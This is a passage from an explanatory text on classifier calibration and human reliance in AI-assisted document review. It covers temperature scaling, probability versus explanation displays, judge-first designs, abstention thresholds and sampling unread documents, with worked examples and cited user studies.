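Here *n_m* is the number of labels in bin *m*, and *n* is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 labels have an average confidence of 0.95, and 90% of them are right. Another 300 average 0.80, and 70% are right. The last 100 average 0.60, and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, suggested a reason. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training error by becoming more confident. They found that a simple remedy called temperature scaling often worked best. It divides the logits by one number, *T*, which the developer fits on labelled documents that the classifier didn't train on. The knee-pain abstract had logits of 1.2 and −0.4. With *T*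 = 2 they become 0.6 and −0.2, and the score falls from 0.83 to

e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^−0.2) = 1.82 / (1.82 + 0.82) = 0.69

The label is still "sound", and with only two labels the queue keeps its order. Any other threshold has to change with the scores, so a threshold of 0.983 would become about 0.88.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on two encoders fine-tuned to recognise emotions in social-media posts. The ECE was about 0.13 on new posts from the dataset an encoder had trained on, and 0.20 to 0.23 on other datasets. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to about 0.05 and 0.06, but it needed labelled posts from each test dataset. Fitting *T* on an encoder's original dataset instead reduced the error on other datasets only to between 0.10 and 0.12. The charity's lawyer would have the same problem, because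 her files are unlike the court's and nobody has labelled any of them.

Calibration alone also doesn't show which labels are wrong. A classifier that is right 88% of the time and gives every label a confidence of 0.88 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which labels to overrule. If the labels used for calibration are faulty, as in the human rights dataset, the scores will match the faulty labels.

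*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act differently on calibrated predictions. In the study, 150 crowdworkers saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 saw predictions of whether borrowers would repay and decided whether to approve their loans. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but the correlation between the predictions and people's decisions rose marginally for rain and fell slightly for loans. Ratings of trust didn't change significantly either.

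This may be because the original predictions were fairly well calibrated. Correcting them moved the average probability by only a few percentage points, and people answered on a five-point scale. A badly overconfident classifier might give a different result.

A second adjustment did bring decisions closer to the predictions. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, so Nizri and colleagues exaggerated the calibrated numbers. If people react to 90% as though it were 80%, the tool shows 90% when the true chance is 80%. Exaggerating the scores seems a bad idea for professional reviewers, who may compare them with their own experience and find them overconfident. The study also didn't measure whether people caught errors.

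### Probabilities or prose

Medical experts have rated a classifier's probability as more helpful than its highlights, but that is only a preference. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often people corrected a model's errors by rejecting its wrong answer and choosing the right one. The participants were university students in science and engineering, in groups of 20. Each group answered ten questions, six of which the model got right. One experiment used visual puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the US law-school admission test.

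| Shown with the model's answer | Errors corrected, visual puzzles | Errors corrected, law-school questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation written by an LLM | 16.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each option | 37.5% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, people corrected more than twice as many errors with probabilities as with fluent explanations. But each figure comes from only 80 judgements, and the differences across the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different models, and each group had its own selection of puzzles, so the format may not explain the difference.

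The explanations did better on the law-school questions, which are closer to document review. People who saw them accepted 89.2% of the model's right answers, compared with 55.0% for those who saw probabilities. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, and they were the only group to beat the model's 60%. The difference in accuracy is clearly significant. The result for corrected errors is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistic for both measures, which is probably a mistake.

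Neither experiment was a fair test of a calibrated score. For the puzzles, the probabilities were raw softmax outputs. For the law-school questions, ChatGPT-5 reported its own confidence when prompted, and that confidence was often very high for wrong answers. Its explanations may also have had an advantage, because the prompt required a sentence or two about every option. If participants saw all of these, they had reasons to consider the other answers as well as the model's.

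### Arguments on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this idea directly by asking high-school graduates, 25 for each type of explanation, to judge an LLM's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

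| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Showing people arguments on both sides was the most effective way to get them to reject wrong answers. Showing the full reasoning produced an equally large gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers, but by making them accept more right ones. The better choice depends on which mistakes do more harm, so a service worried about letting flawed trials through should prefer the two-sided arguments.

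The evidence is weak, though. The difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements out of a hundred, which could easily be chance, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for it. People who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of the model's answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with two-sided ones. These groups were probably small, but the result suggests that adding two-sided explanations to a tool for experts may make their judgements less accurate.

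For the knee-pain abstract, a two-sided explanation might list random allocation and blinded assessors as strengths, and the failure to report dropouts as a weakness. Mentioning dropouts would be useful even if the classifier had ignored them, because the reviewer would know to look for them in the full article. An LLM could write such a list from McMaster's criteria without knowing the classifier's score. In that case, the tool should present the list as a checklist, not as an account of how the classifier reached its label.

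### Judging first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three ways of doing this with 199 crowdworkers, who replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In one design, people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

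The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the suggestion was wrong.

| | Followed the AI | Chose correctly | Made another error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| The three designs combined | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| No AI | – | 49% | – |

The designs reduced over-reliance considerably, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, the difference in over-reliance was no longer significant. Overall accuracy, which includes the questions where the AI was right, didn't improve either. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that judging first is better than a delay.

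People rated the three designs as more complex than an immediate suggestion (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences weren't significant overall. Across the whole experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues don't report how much time each design took. A 30-second wait would add more than eight hours to screening 1,000 abstracts. Judging first adds no fixed delay, but the reviewer has to read every document as carefully as if there were no classifier, so she loses most of the time the tool might have saved her. Judging first makes more sense where two people would otherwise read each document and the model can replace one of them, as in the first workflow Qin and colleagues tried.

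Some evidence suggests that experts need this protection too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared tools that lead with a recommendation to tools that help people examine hypotheses. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they needed before deciding, which changed the kinds of errors they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

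Judging first can also make people stubborn. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved puzzles before seeing the model's answer. When the two answers differed, students switched to the model's 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. This pattern is useful only if people are more confident when they are right.

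### Withholding uncertain labels

A classifier can also abstain, giving no label when its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose it mislabels 118 of 1,000 abstracts, matching the error rate of the best McMaster classifier. The service withholds the 200 least confident labels, 70 of which are wrong, and a reviewer judges those abstracts unaided. The other 800 labels contain 48 errors, so the error rate among the labels she sees falls from 11.8% to 6%.

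The remaining errors are harder to catch. The classifier made them with high confidence, and she now sees an error in one of every 17 labels instead of one in eight or nine. She may also assume the tool would have abstained if there were any doubt. Abstention therefore works best for errors a reviewer might have caught anyway and does little about shortcuts, which can produce errors with very high confidence.

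Cohen and colleagues calculated what a similar rule would have achieved on their puzzles. The rule used the model's answer when the model's top two probabilities were more than ten percentage points apart, and the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The gain would have come entirely from accepting more of the model's right answers (95.0% instead of 75.8%), as the share of its errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. Nobody worked under this rule, and the participants had already seen the model's answers when they gave their own.

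A developer can choose the threshold so that the error rate among the labels shown very probably stays below a limit, such as 5%. The calculation uses labelled documents and doesn't assume that the scores are calibrated. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that calibration still matters in practice, because temperature scaling spread out the scores and made a wider range of thresholds useful. The guarantee assumes that future documents resemble the labelled ones. It also covers only the overall error rate, so the rate could be much higher for one type of document, such as translated letters.

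### Sampling the unread pile

All these measures apply only to documents that somebody opens. To estimate how many relevant documents the classifier ranked too low for anyone to read, a firm has to read a random sample of the rejected documents.

Suppose a law firm's reviewers find 180 relevant documents near the top of the queue and leave 10,000 unread. A lawyer then reads a random 1,500 of these and finds three more relevant ones. That is 0.2% of the sample, so the best estimate for the whole pile is

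10,000 × 3 / 1,500 = 20

Three is a small number, and another sample could easily have contained one or seven. An exact 95% interval consists of every total that would make a result of three reasonably likely. The chance of finding three or more would have been about 1% if the pile had held only four relevant documents, and the chance of finding three or fewer would have been just over 2% if it had held 56. Both are below the usual cut-off of 2.5% at each end, so the interval runs from 5 to 55. The lawyer has already found three, so between 2 and 52 relevant documents remain unread.

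The firm can use the same interval to estimate what share of the relevant documents the original review found. The best estimate is 180 out of 200, or 90%, but it could be as high as 97% (180 out of 185) or as low as 77% (180 out of 235). If the firm has promised the court at least 80%, it can't tell from this sample whether it has met that target. Even if the lawyer had found no relevant documents in the sample, the pile could still have held as many as 22.

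The calculation assumes that the lawyer recognises every relevant document in the sample. If she misses some, the true total is probably higher. She should read the sample without seeing the scores, because knowing that the classifier rejected a document might make her less likely to call it relevant.

Random reading finds misses slowly because most of the documents are irrelevant. At a minute each, 1,500 documents take 25 hours. But the firm can now investigate why the classifier scored the three misses so low. If nearest neighbours or highlighted words suggest that all three are short replies in long email chains, the lawyer can search the rest of the pile for similar emails. She could also look for documents with a low overall score and one high-scoring snippet, as in the manatee example. These searches should find more misses per hour than random reading, but they can't replace the random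 sample because documents chosen for a particular feature don't represent the rest of the pile.
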